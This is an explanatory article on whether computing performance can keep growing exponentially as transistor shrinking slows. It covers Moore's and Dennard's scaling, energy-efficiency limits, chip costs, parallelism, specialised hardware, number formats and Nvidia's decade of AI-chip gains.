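# Can computing power and programming knowledge keep growing exponentially after transistors stop shrinking?

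## The claim and the quantities it is about

A computer chip is a small piece of silicon that carries a circuit of transistors, which are switches that turn a current on or off. Chip makers have put more transistors on each chip since the early 1960s, and for most of that time the number has doubled about every two years. Engineers call this pattern Moore's law, after Intel co-founder Gordon Moore. Much of the growth came from miniaturisation, or making the transistors and wires on a chip smaller, and for decades the smaller transistors also switched faster. According to *if transistors can't get smaller, then software developers have to get smarter*, a news account from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, a thousand transistors laid end to end are now no wider than a human hair, and the laboratory's researchers think miniaturisation is near its limit.

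Some people expect computers to keep improving all the same, because programmers keep learning how to do more with the hardware they have. As an argument, that expectation has four premises:

1. Computing power has grown exponentially for decades.
2. Knowledge of programming has grown exponentially too. This covers devising algorithms (step-by-step methods for solving a problem) and turning them into fast programs.
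3. Miniaturisation will stall.
4. Growing knowledge of programming will then sustain the exponential growth of what computers can do.

Hardly anyone disputes the history in premise 1, as long as the measure of computing power is specified. By at least one measure, exponential growth ended about twenty years ago.

Premise 3, that miniaturisation will stall, also has wide support, and the disagreement is mostly about when. In *What's next for computing?*, Koomey (2026) describes Moore's law as "definitely slowing", based on a processor database with figures through 2025 that he and colleagues at MIT have built. *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026) reports that imec, a Belgian chip research centre, lists new generations of chips up to 2038, which is evidence against an early end. (Names such as "0.3nm" are labels for a generation and no longer give the size of any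 part of a transistor.) *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026) reports that IBM announced a prototype in June 2026 with nearly twice the transistor density of its 2021 chip. But a doubling in five years is well short of Moore's pace, and IBM's engineers achieved it with a design that stacks transistors on top of one another, which is not the same as shrinking them. The prototype is therefore evidence against a full stop but not much evidence against a slowdown.

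The claims about knowledge are far more contentious. There is no agreed unit for knowledge of programming, so it is hard to say what would make premise 2 true. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) makes a similar claim, that the performance of chess algorithms grew exponentially alongside the hardware. But the performance of algorithms is a product of knowledge and need not grow at the same rate.

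The closest published work to premise 4 is *There's Plenty of Room at the Top*, by Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020). They call chip physics and manufacturing the "Bottom" of computing, and software, algorithms and hardware design the "Top", and they look to the Top for the gains that the Bottom can no longer supply. But according to the abstract, these gains will be "opportunistic, uneven, and sporadic", with diminishing returns, which is a poor description of exponential growth. The Top also includes chip design, which is not programming. For both reasons, one can accept the whole paper and still reject premise 4.

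### Moore's law and the arithmetic of growth

*Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) bases its projection on cost, not speed. Moore, then director of research at the early chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, tracked the number of components per chip at which each component is cheapest. Adding components at first lowers the cost of each one, because they share the cost of the silicon and its package. Past a certain point, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the cheapest number at 50 in 1965, estimated that it had been doubling roughly every year, and projected 65,000 for 1975. He considered the rate over the longer term "a bit more uncertain", but saw no reason for it to change much for at least ten years.

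Doubling every year is a case of exponential growth, which means growth at a constant percentage rate. A quantity that grows by a fraction g each year is (1 + g)^t times as large after t years. Its doubling time is ln 2 / ln(1 + g), where ln is the natural logarithm.

| Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70 years | 1.1-fold |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6-fold |
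| 41% | 2 years | 32-fold |
| 60% | 18 months | 110-fold |
| 100% | 1 year | 1,024-fold |

The modern form of Moore's law is a doubling of transistor counts every two years, or growth of 41% a year. People often quote 18 months instead, and Princeton CITP uses that figure for "computing power". It goes back to David House, an Intel executive, who estimated in 1975 that chip performance would double every 18 months because transistors would become both more numerous and faster. The 1% row comes from the Princeton post's example of a savings account at 1% interest, which shows that exponential growth can be slow.

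Most measures of computing are products of several factors. The growth factors multiply too, so their logarithms add. For example, if hardware became 40% faster every year and programmers separately made their programs 10% faster every year, the computer would do a given job 1.4 × 1.1 = 1.54 times as fast each year. In base-2 logarithms, which count doublings, hardware would contribute 0.485 doublings a year and programming 0.138, for a total of 0.623. Speed would therefore double every 1.6 years and rise 75-fold in a decade.

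If hardware stops improving but programs still get 10% faster every year, growth is still exponential, but the doubling time rises from 1.6 years to 7.3 and the gain over a decade falls from a factor of 75 to 2.6. To keep the old pace, programmers would have to raise their yearly improvement from 10% to 54% as soon as the hardware stopped improving. Premise 4 therefore has a weak reading and a strong one. On the weak reading, growth continues at some constant percentage, and steady improvement in programming is enough. On the strong reading, growth continues as fast as before, so progress in programming has to accelerate.

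Moore worked through a real case of this kind in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* (1975). He split the 65,000-fold increase in components per chip that annual doubling implied since 1959 into factors. Chips had grown about 20-fold in area, and finer lines had raised density about 32-fold, which together made 640. He attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", because engineers had learned to waste less of the chip on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components from each other. In doublings, area accounted for about 4.3, finer lines for 5 and cleverness for 6.6. Moore judged that cleverness could add at most another factor of four. Area and finer lines alone would have given a doubling about every 21 months, and he forecast that growth would slow to roughly one doubling every two years by the end of the decade. The Computer History Museum's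 *1965*, a short history of the law, adds that his newer data included more microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Carver Mead, a professor at Caltech, popularised the name "Moore's law" soon afterwards.

Smaller components thus accounted for only 5 of the first 16 doublings, so Moore's law was never simply a law of shrinking. In 1975 ingenuity was reaching its limit while components kept shrinking, and premises 3 and 4 imply the reverse for the coming decades. Because that ingenuity concerned circuit layout, the episode proves nothing about programming, but it does show that know-how can have a limit. Once components fill the whole surface of a chip, no layout can fit in more of the same size.

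### Six measures of computing

"Computing power" can refer to any of the first five quantities below, and in writing about AI often to the sixth.

| Quantity | What it measures | A way to raise it without smaller transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | The number of switches on one chip | Larger chips, or several layers of transistors |
| Speed of one processor | Operations per second on a task where each step waits for the one before | Better processor design |
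| Price-performance | Computations per second that a fixed sum of money buys | Cheaper manufacturing |
| Computations per joule | Computations for each unit of energy | Chips that do only one kind of task |
| Total computing power installed | Computations per second of all machines together | More machines |
| Effective compute | Physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency | Better algorithms |

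A manufacturer can double the transistors on a chip without making each processor faster, by putting two processors on it in place of one. Chip makers did this in the 2000s, after Dennard scaling (the rule that smaller transistors use proportionally less power) broke down. Larus (2008), in *Spending Moore's Dividend*, treated the arrival of these multicore chips as the end of improvement in sequential performance, the speed of a program that takes one step at a time. Slides from the National Research Council (2011) date the stall in exponential performance growth to 2004. Transistor counts kept rising after that. A program benefits from the extra processors only if a programmer can divide its work among them, which is why MIT CSAIL plots serial speed, parallel speed and clock frequency as separate curves.

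Price-performance can also diverge from transistor counts. In *The end of Moore's Law?*, an essay for the OECD, Kressel explains that the cost of producing each transistor rises at the smallest sizes, because manufacturing takes special ultraviolet light sources and repeated exposures. Only the most demanding applications then justify the newest chips. Kressel also doubts that there is any single reliable measure of progress in computing, because computing systems differ so much in scale and purpose.

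Total installed computing power is the easiest quantity to raise. Building a second, identical data centre doubles it without changing transistors per chip, processor speed, price-performance or computations per joule. The cost and the electricity bill also double. MIT Technology Review's *The Download* (2026) reports that the easy shrinking of transistors has stalled and companies are turning to ever-bigger data centres. How far that can go depends on money and energy. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) calculates the computation behind an AI model as electrical power times elapsed time times computation per unit of energy. If power and time are fixed, computation can grow only through greater efficiency.

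Effective compute is the only one of the six quantities that includes knowledge of algorithms. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Algorithmic efficiency rises when a method reaches the same result with fewer operations. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a newsletter post from a research group that tracks trends in AI, defines effective compute in the usual way, as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a quarter as many operations as the old one, a training run of 100 units with the new method matches a run of 400 units with the old one.

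Hardware and knowledge gains multiply only if they apply to the same task; a faster way of sorting names does not speed up video compression. The comparison also needs a fixed reference method. Without one, *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* warns, a new definition of compute can hide an engineering gain. More seriously, the gain may depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore replaces the single multiplier with a function f(C), defined so that the new method with C/f(C) operations matches the old method with C. Suppose f is 5 for a small run and 20 for a large one. A laboratory that moves from small runs to large ones will then record a fourfold rise in efficiency without having discovered anything. In that case, hardware and knowledge are not separate factors like those in the invented example, and a stall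 in hardware also slows the gains from knowledge.

Premise 4 is that what computers can do will keep growing, but this is not one of the six quantities. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that AI capability has no interval scale, on which each additional unit is the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius is the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, it is unclear what "growing exponentially" would mean. In chess, for example, Princeton CITP notes that computers' Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, rose in a nearly straight line for over 30 years while hardware and algorithms improved exponentially, and concludes that returns were diminishing. But a 100-point Elo lead corresponds to a 64% expected score, and each further 100 points multiplies the odds by the same factor of about 1.8, so the same machines improved exponentially when measured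 by their odds against a fixed opponent.

### Why AI forecasts depend on the answer

Many forecasts of AI, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, extrapolate the growth of computing. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses spending and price-performance to calculate the physical computation available each year, then adjusts for better algorithms to get effective compute. It compares the result with an estimate of the compute that transformative AI would require. Slower growth in spending, price-performance or algorithmic efficiency makes the forecast date for transformative AI later.

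How much a slowdown in computing power would slow AI progress depends on whether algorithms improve independently of it. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, modelled the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. In their equations, the growth rates of training compute and algorithms add, as in the arithmetic above, but algorithms improve only through experiments that use computing power. Halving the growth of computing power therefore halves the growth in task length in the long run. Using OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, they estimated that agents able to complete month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. This estimate assumes that computing power, not researchers' labour, limits the discovery of better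 algorithms. In an appendix, they let labour contribute too, and a slowdown in computing power then causes less delay, as long as the research workforce keeps growing.

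## How smaller transistors gave growth, and what has slowed

For about thirty years, smaller transistors were also faster, and a chip full of them ran no hotter than its predecessor. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and his colleagues explained why in 1974. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, broke down around 2005, but transistor counts kept rising near Moore's pace for roughly another decade. People often call both the breakdown and the later slowdown in transistor counts "the end of Moore's law", although they had different causes and only the breakdown was abrupt.

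### One Dennard step

A transistor has a channel that carries current and an electrode above it called the gate, with a thin insulating layer between them. A voltage on the gate lets current through the channel. To switch the transistor, the circuit must move charge onto or off the gate. This charge is CV, where V is the voltage and C is the capacitance, or charge per volt. A current I takes CV/I seconds to deliver it. A transistor that switches f times a second uses power in proportion to CV²f.

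Dennard's recipe was to multiply every length in the transistor by the same factor, and the voltage as well. The electric field inside the transistor, which is voltage divided by distance, then stays the same. Chip makers have usually aimed for a factor of 0.7 per generation, because 0.7 × 0.7 is close to one half. The rest is arithmetic:

- Area is length times width, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. About twice as many transistors fit on the chip.
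- Capacitance is proportional to the gate's area divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it falls to 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7.
- Current is proportional to V² divided by the thickness of the insulator, so it also falls to 0.49 / 0.7 = 0.7.
- Switching delay, CV/I, becomes 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.7 = 0.7. The clock, which sets the pace of the chip's steps, can run 1 / 0.7 = 1.43 times as fast.
- Power per transistor, CV²f, becomes 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.43 = 0.49.
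- Power per unit of area is 0.49 / 0.49 = 1, exactly what it was before.

A chip of the same size, using the same power, could therefore do 2.04 × 1.43 = 2.9 times as much switching as the one before it, or about one and a half doublings per generation. Moore's law accounts for one doubling, and the faster clock added the extra half. The lower voltage kept the chip from overheating.

### Why the voltage stopped falling

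A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a certain level, the threshold voltage. Below the threshold, a little current still leaks through. At room temperature, this leakage current falls at best tenfold for every 60 millivolts the gate voltage drops below the threshold. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives this figure. (CMOS is the type of circuit in nearly all of today's processors.) The figure depends on temperature, not on the transistor's size, which is why Dennard's recipe fails here. If the threshold is 0.3 volts, one Dennard step lowers it by 90 millivolts, to 0.21 volts, and the leakage current rises by a factor of 10^(90/60), or about 32.

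For decades this hardly mattered, because leakage was so small. According to Ho and colleagues, it rose from about 0.01% of switching power in the 1-micrometre generation of chips to roughly 10% by the 100-nanometre generation. Chip makers could not tolerate many more increases of that size, so they stopped lowering the threshold. The supply voltage has to exceed the threshold by enough to drive a strong current, so it stopped falling too. Ho and colleagues cite an estimate that puts the practical minimum at 0.5 volts, with 0.2 volts to keep leakage down and another 0.3 volts to deliver the current. Processors now run at around 0.7 volts.

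New transistor shapes later stopped most of the leakage. In the FinFET, which chip makers adopted in the 2010s, the gate covers three sides of the channel and shuts off the current much more completely. Forecasts from the early 2000s that leakage would soon consume most of a processor's power were wrong. But a better gate can only bring a transistor closer to the 60-millivolt limit, so the FinFET did not restore Dennard scaling.

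The table compares a full Dennard step with the same shrink at constant voltage and clock speed. Each number is a multiple of the previous generation's value.

| Quantity | Voltage falls to 0.7 | Voltage and clock stay constant |
|---|---|---|
| Transistors per unit of area | 2.04 | 2.04 |
| Energy per switch (CV²) | 0.34 | 0.7 |
| Clock speed | 1.43 | 1 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1.43 |
| Switching per unit of area at the old power | 2.9 | 1.43 |

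If the voltage stays constant, a shrunken chip produces 43% more heat per unit of area even at the same clock speed, and a faster clock adds more. Intel cancelled two planned processors, Tejas and Jayhawk, in 2004. Since about 2005, the fastest processors have run at 4 to 6 gigahertz (billions of clock cycles per second), despite many forecasts of far higher speeds.

The same arithmetic explains dark silicon, the part of a chip that must stay switched off at any given moment to keep the rest from overheating. If the cooling can remove only as much heat as before, 70% of the transistors can be active after one constant-voltage generation, and 34% after three. Designers can fill the dark area with circuits for special tasks, which sit idle most of the time anyway. Miniaturisation remained useful after 2005 because the number of active transistors still grew by 43% per generation. But the switching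 a chip could do at a fixed power now grew by only half a doubling per generation, down from one and a half.

### The measured slowdown

In 2010, Jonathan Koomey documented that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1940s, a pattern now called Koomey's law. The trend began with vacuum tubes, so Dennard scaling cannot fully explain it. In 2016, Koomey and the chip engineer Samuel Naffziger found that the doubling time since 2000 had been about 2.6 years. Ho and colleagues give nearly the same figures, 1.5 and 2.7 years, and also 2.7 years for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

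Lengthening the doubling time from 1.57 to 2.6 years lowers the growth rate from 56% a year to 31%, and the gain over a decade from a factor of 83 to a factor of 14. This slowdown is severe, but growth is still exponential and faster than the table would suggest. The table's half a doubling per generation, with a new generation every two years, would mean a doubling time of almost four years. Part of the difference must come from the years before 2005, when voltages were still falling, and part from better chip design. Design can raise efficiency a lot over short periods. The processor maker AMD raised the efficiency of its mobile chips 31.7-fold between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years, and Koomey, who reviewed the data, credited design and optimisation.

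The newest evidence on transistor counts comes from a processor database that Koomey and colleagues at MIT have built. He first showed results from it on 16 October 2026 and planned the official release for a supercomputing conference in November. His graph compares the geometric mean of the number of transistors per CPU (a computer's general-purpose processor) from 1975 to 2025 with the line that doubling every two years would have produced. This mean is a good guide to what the industry sells but an imperfect one to what it can make, because it drops if companies release more small, cheap processors, even when the technology is no worse. Other observers also see slower growth, and Physics World dates its start to the mid-2010s, about ten years after Dennard scaling failed.

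Each generation also brings smaller gains than it used to. Ryckaert, who directs research on chip scaling at imec, described the usual gains as half the area, 40% less power and 15% more speed, in an article based partly on a 2019 conference talk. Dennard's recipe would have given 43% more speed. If area falls by half and power by only 40%, power per unit of area rises by 20%, and chipmakers have to manage the extra heat. *CMOS goes 3D* (van Gerven, 2024) reports that gains in power and performance had been slowing for more than a decade.

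### What "2 nm" measures, and the roadmap to 2038

Part of the slowdown is hard to see because the numbers in the names of chip generations kept shrinking on schedule. A name such as "2 nm" once referred to a real length on the chip but is now a label, and even the companies that use such names can confuse the two. IBM's *Introducing the first sub-1 nanometer node chip*, about the stacked prototype of June 2026, describes its transistor nodes near the top as 0.7 nanometres wide, and only further down explains that the number refers to a generation of chips, not the width of the wires.

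Imec's roadmap gives the lengths that do matter, and Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains them. Designers build a chip's logic from small standard blocks called cells. A cell's width depends mainly on the distance from one transistor gate to the next. Its height is the number of parallel wiring tracks multiplied by the space each track takes up. The table compares N2, the "2 nm" generation of 2026, with A3, the "0.3 nm" generation that imec expects around 2038. The last column and A3's space per track are calculated from imec's figures.

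| Measure | N2 | A3 | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between gates | 48 nm | 39 nm | 1.23 |
| Space per wiring track | 22 nm | 17 nm | 1.32 |
| Tracks per cell | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Cell height | 132 nm | 50 nm | 2.64 |
| Gate distance × cell height | 6,336 nm² | 1,950 nm² | 3.25 |

By imec's figures, density rises 3.25-fold in the twelve years from the 2 nm node to the 0.3 nm node, or one doubling about every seven years. Moore's pace of one doubling every two years would give a 64-fold gain. If the node names were actual lengths, the gain would be 44-fold.

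Even this modest gain comes mostly from rearranging the chip's parts. Halving the number of tracks accounts for one of the 1.7 doublings, which imec plans to achieve by moving the power wires to the back of the chip and then stacking transistors. Shorter distances account for the other 0.7, a rate of one doubling in about 17 years. In 1975 Moore expected the reverse. He thought that clever layout could add little more and that finer lines would sustain the trend.

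The calculation leaves out imec's plans for chips with several complete layers of circuits, which would put more transistors on a chip without making any cell smaller. But the roadmap is only a plan, and it comes from an organisation that depends on chip research. Chips also cannot grow much in area, another of Moore's three factors in 1975. The machines that print circuits cannot expose a single chip larger than about 800 square millimetres, as TechSpot explains, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, already measures 814. Beyond that size, a manufacturer has to join several chips in one package.

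MIT Technology Review's description of easy shrinking as "stalled" is therefore fair for clock speed, but growth in transistor density and transistor counts has only slowed. On-chip memory came close to stalling. The Next Web's *IBM says it has built the first sub-1nm chip technology* (2026) notes that memory cells have been hard to shrink in recent generations. *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026), a summary of a later article in the magazine, makes a similar distinction, describing Moore's law as slowed and Dennard's as ended.

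### Stacked transistors and atom-thin channels

Logic circuits need two kinds of transistor, n-type and p-type, which turn on at opposite voltages. Today they lie side by side, but a complementary field-effect transistor, or CFET, stacks one on top of the other, so the pair takes up much less of the chip's surface. Shilov reports that imec thinks production could begin around 2033, with the A7 generation.

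Laboratory results on test devices are encouraging but early. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, from September 2026, reports a new way to connect the lower transistor from the back of the wafer, the silicon disc that chips are made on. The new connection increased the current through the lower transistors fivefold and raised the share of them that worked from 45% to 85%. A commercial processor has tens of billions of transistors, so manufacturers need failure rates many orders of magnitude lower than 15%.

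IBM's prototype follows the same idea, with transistors that are both stacked and staggered. IBM (2026) has built the structure and shown that an inverter, the simplest logic circuit, works in it. Compared with its 2021 chip, IBM projects up to 50% more performance or 70% better energy efficiency. The Next Web points out that no single chip would deliver both. A 70% gain over five years means efficiency would double every six and a half years, compared with every 2.6 years recently, so better transistors alone would not sustain even the reduced version of Koomey's law. IBM expects production to start in five years at the earliest. It sold its factories in 2014, so another company will have to make the chips. In October, IBM (2026) announced further research on the design with Siemens.

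Stacking transistors concentrates their heat in the same area without lowering the energy each one uses, a drawback that shrinking did not have in Dennard's day. According to Shilov, imec expects heat per unit of area to rise in proportion to the number of transistors, and hot spots to get worse. Unless energy per switch falls as fast as density rises, more of the stack will have to stay switched off at any given time.

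The last entry on the roadmap replaces the silicon channel with a sheet of another material only a few atoms thick. A gate can control a channel that thin even when it is very short, so gates could be placed closer together again. In June 2026 imec, the lithography company ASML and the chip maker TSMC announced n-type and p-type transistors of this kind on a full-size 300-millimetre wafer. The n-type transistors use molybdenum disulphide and the p-type use a tungsten compound (Semiconductor Today, 2026). The shortest channels measured 28 nanometres, and 94% of the transistors worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *Post-silicon era gets closer*. The gates were 50 nanometres apart, about the same as in current silicon chips. The experiment therefore shows that the new materials can match silicon's spacing, but not whether they can improve on it.

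### What a transistor costs

Moore's original argument was about cost, and rising costs may stop miniaturisation before physical limits do. Rock's law, named after the early Intel investor Arthur Rock, is the observation that the price of a chip factory doubles about every four years. The industry could afford this while the number of transistors on each wafer quadrupled in the same period, because the factory cost per transistor still fell by half. Part of the factory's price is equipment such as ASML's newest lithography machines, which print the circuit pattern on the wafer and cost $380 million each, according to TechSpot.

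Ryckaert's figures allow a rough estimate of when transistors stop getting cheaper. By his account, each generation halved the area of a circuit and cut its cost by 35%. A given area of finished silicon must therefore have become 0.65 / 0.5 = 1.3 times as expensive each generation, and transistors got cheaper only because that area held twice as many. On imec's roadmap, density rises by about 27% in each of the five generations from N2 to A3. If silicon keeps getting 30% more expensive each generation, the cost per transistor will rise by 2 or 3% each time instead of falling.

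That is a projection from older cost figures, and the real increase could be smaller or larger. It fits Kressel's statement that each transistor already costs more at the smallest sizes. Miller, in *Are we reaching the limits of Moore's Law?*, warns that rising costs put the computing revolution at risk. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2025) disputes the widespread belief that computing will always get cheaper and states that "the future will not look like the past". If the cost per transistor stays flat, a chip with twice as many transistors costs twice as much. Moore's law could then continue for the largest chips with little improvement in price-performance.

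### How far silicon is from its physical limits

Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that erasing information has a minimum cost in energy. Before erasure, a bit can be in either of two states; afterwards it is in one known state. Thermodynamics does not allow that loss of disorder for free, and the surroundings have to take it up as heat. The least amount is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At a room temperature of 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. (Ho and colleagues print 4 × 10⁻²¹, which is kT without the ln 2, but the slip is too small to affect their conclusions.)

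Today's chips use less than a million times this minimum, according to *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending*. They can't close that whole gap, because random heat would keep flipping a bit held at the minimum energy, and reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times as much. Each arithmetic operation also switches many transistors, and each switch has to charge a wire.

Ho and colleagues tried to estimate how much of the gap ordinary silicon logic can close. They wrote the least energy per operation as the sum of two terms:

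E = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (wire capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × V²)

They then gave each quantity a plausible range. A circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers, for example, needs about 300 transistors, of which perhaps a tenth switch at any one time, so the minimum is 30 switches per operation. Control circuits and other overheads could raise that to 3,000. The capacitance per metre of the wires hardly depends on their size and stayed the same from 2007 to 2022, but the researchers allowed for a tenfold improvement. They used a voltage range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. In theory a transistor can still switch at 0.036 volts, but they judged that unrealistic in a working processor.

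They drew values at random from these ranges many times and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule. Since a 16-bit multiplication takes roughly 16 times the work of a 4-bit one, this is equivalent to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ sixteen-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². One standard deviation is a factor of five in either direction, so the remaining gain could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

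A 207-fold improvement in efficiency is 7.7 doublings. At one doubling every 2.6 years, counting from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach that limit around 2042. They would reach a 40-fold limit around 2036 and a 1,000-fold limit around 2048. Newer chips have already made some of this improvement. If efficiency improves only as fast as IBM projects for its prototype, chips won't reach the limit for half a century, and the slow pace of improvement will matter much more than the limit.

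The true ceiling is probably lower for many programs, because Ho and colleagues assumed short wires like those inside an arithmetic unit, while most programs also fetch data from separate memory chips. Reading a single bit from those chips takes about 5 picojoules, some thirty times the energy of a 16-bit operation. Reversible circuits could in principle exceed the ceiling, because they recover the energy of each switch, which ordinary circuits turn into heat, and Landauer's limit does not apply to a computation that erases nothing. They would require the hardware to be thoroughly redesigned, and Ho and colleagues left them out.

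As long as electricity costs money, a limit on energy efficiency also limits price-performance. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. Even if the chips were free, a buyer would get only 11 times as much computation for the same money. If efficiency also rose by a factor of 207, the total possible gain from ordinary silicon would be about 2,300-fold, or 11 doublings, which would take 22 years at Moore's pace of one doubling every two years.

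## More computing without smaller transistors

A computer can do more work with transistors of the same size by splitting a job among many processors, using circuits built for that job, calculating with shorter numbers, or combining several pieces of silicon so that they act as one chip. Its owner can also buy more computers. AI computing has grown in all of these ways since about 2012, and according to Nvidia, the design changes contributed far more than smaller transistors did. But most of these methods can be repeated only a limited number of times.

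### Parallel processing and Amdahl's law

Splitting a program among several processors speeds up only the part that can be split. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967, and engineers now call the resulting formula Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of the running time is serial, so that each step has to wait for the one before, and N processors share the rest equally, the speed-up is

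S = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on one processor, and 5 of those minutes are serial. Ten processors finish the other 95 minutes of work in 9.5 minutes, so the job takes 14.5 minutes and runs 6.9 times as fast. With 100 processors the speed-up is 16.8, and with 1,000 it is 19.6. The job can never take less than 5 minutes, so the speed-up can't exceed 20. Going from 100 processors to 1,000 costs ten times as much and makes the job only 17% faster.

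The maximum speedup from adding processors depends on how much of the program must run serially. A programmer who cuts that part from 5% to 1% raises the maximum from 20 times to 100 times. Such programming knowledge therefore determines how much of the hardware is useful.

The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with bigger machines usually take on bigger problems. If a job needs 5 minutes of serial work and then 95 minutes of parallel work on each of 1,000 processors, it takes 100 minutes. One processor would need 95,005 minutes, about 950 times as long. AI training is similar because it applies the same arithmetic to enormous numbers of examples, so AI companies can use hundreds of thousands of chips at once, while many ordinary programs gain little from a tenth processor.

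### Specialised chips and shorter numbers

A general-purpose processor spends most of its energy on overhead, such as fetching each instruction, decoding it and finding the numbers to work on. *Hardware for Deep Learning* (Dally, 2023), a talk by Nvidia's chief scientist, gives the example of adding two 16-bit integers. The addition takes 32 femtojoules, but the whole instruction takes 250 picojoules, nearly 8,000 times as much.

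A specialised chip does more arithmetic per instruction. Dally estimates that each GPU instruction has an energy overhead of about 30 picojoules, whatever the instruction does. The last column is calculated from his figures, which are for an old 45-nanometre process.

| GPU instruction | Energy for arithmetic | Overhead | Share spent on arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 16-bit multiply-and-add | 1.5 pJ | 30 pJ | 5% |
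| Four multiply-and-adds together | 6 pJ | 30 pJ | 17% |
| Small matrix multiplication, 16-bit | 110 pJ | 30 pJ | 79% |
| Small matrix multiplication, 8-bit | 160 pJ | 30 pJ | 84% |

Matrix instructions have thus removed nearly all the waste that they can. Eliminating the remaining overhead would save only another 16% of the energy.

Chips designed for a single task can achieve much larger speedups than GPUs. Dally's examples include Darwin, a design for assembling DNA sequences that runs up to 15,000 times as fast on part of the work. But Amdahl's law applies here too, so a special circuit that does 80% of a program's work can't make the program more than five times as fast. Such a chip is also of little use for other tasks, and a change of method can make it obsolete. Dally, Turakhia and Han add in *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* that the algorithm often has to change to suit the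 chip. Some of the apparent progress in hardware is therefore progress in algorithms.

Shorter numbers save energy because multiplying two n-bit numbers takes about n² one-bit multiplications. In Dally's figures, a 32-bit integer multiplication uses 3.1 picojoules and an 8-bit one uses 0.2, about a sixteenth as much. Moving an 8-bit number takes a quarter of the energy of moving a 32-bit one. This smaller saving matters because reading one 32-bit number from a separate memory chip takes 640 picojoules. Neural networks can work despite the rounding errors that shorter numbers cause, but many scientific calculations cannot.

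Using shorter numbers in a chip's arithmetic is the clearest case of a gain that runs out. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), common formats have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with "little or no room to shrink further". A 4-bit number can take 16 values, a 2-bit number four and a 1-bit number two. Halving the length roughly doubles a chip's speed, so even 1-bit arithmetic would be only about four times as fast as 4-bit.

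Designers can still choose a better set of 16 values for 4-bit numbers to represent. Dally calculates that evenly spaced values cause rounding errors of up to 33%, while values spaced by equal ratios keep the error within 9%. Nvidia has also tried giving every group of 16 to 64 numbers its own scale. These methods make 4-bit arithmetic usable for more tasks, but they don't halve the number of bits again.

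### Joined and stacked chips

To get past the size limit on a single chip, manufacturers place several pieces of silicon, called chiplets, side by side on a base with dense wiring. Nvidia's B200, from 2024, joins two pieces of the maximum size so that programs can treat them as one GPU. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* explains that this method raises the cost per transistor because manufacturers have to make the base as well as the chips. Designers can recover some of the money by making less demanding parts with older, cheaper processes.

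Memory makers stack their chips and connect the layers with wires through the silicon. The result, high-bandwidth memory, sits next to the processor and supplies data much faster than ordinary memory. On the B200 it delivers 8 terabytes a second.

Joining two pieces of silicon saves energy on moving data between them but does not otherwise make either one more efficient. The joined chip's cost and power use are closer to those of two chips than to those of one better chip. A B200 uses about a kilowatt, and a rack of 72 uses 120 kilowatts, according to Stanford University. Air cooling cannot remove the heat from such a rack.

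### Where Nvidia's thousandfold gain came from

In 2012, Nvidia's K20X chip did 3.94 trillion operations a second on the arithmetic that AI models use. Ten years later, the H100 did 4,000 trillion, about 1,000 times as many. Dally split this gain into four factors. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the account to the B200, which does 20,000 trillion.

| Source of gain | K20X to H100 | In doublings | K20X to B200 |
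|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter numbers | 16 | 4.0 | 32 |
| More arithmetic per instruction | 12.5 | 3.6 | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 | 1.3 | 3 |
| Skipping zeros | 2 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Twice the silicon | none | none | 2 |
| Product | 1,000 | 10 | 4,800 |

The products are close to the measured ratios of 1,015 and 5,076, but the individual factors are less certain. The factor of 16 for shorter numbers matches the energy figures for going from 32 bits to 8. The factor of 12.5 for richer instructions is also plausible, since the energy table above implies a maximum of about 18. The factor of 2 for skipping zeros applies only if the programmer has arranged the model so that two of every four numbers are zero. Otherwise, the H100 does 2,000 trillion operations a second, and the decade's gain is 500-fold.

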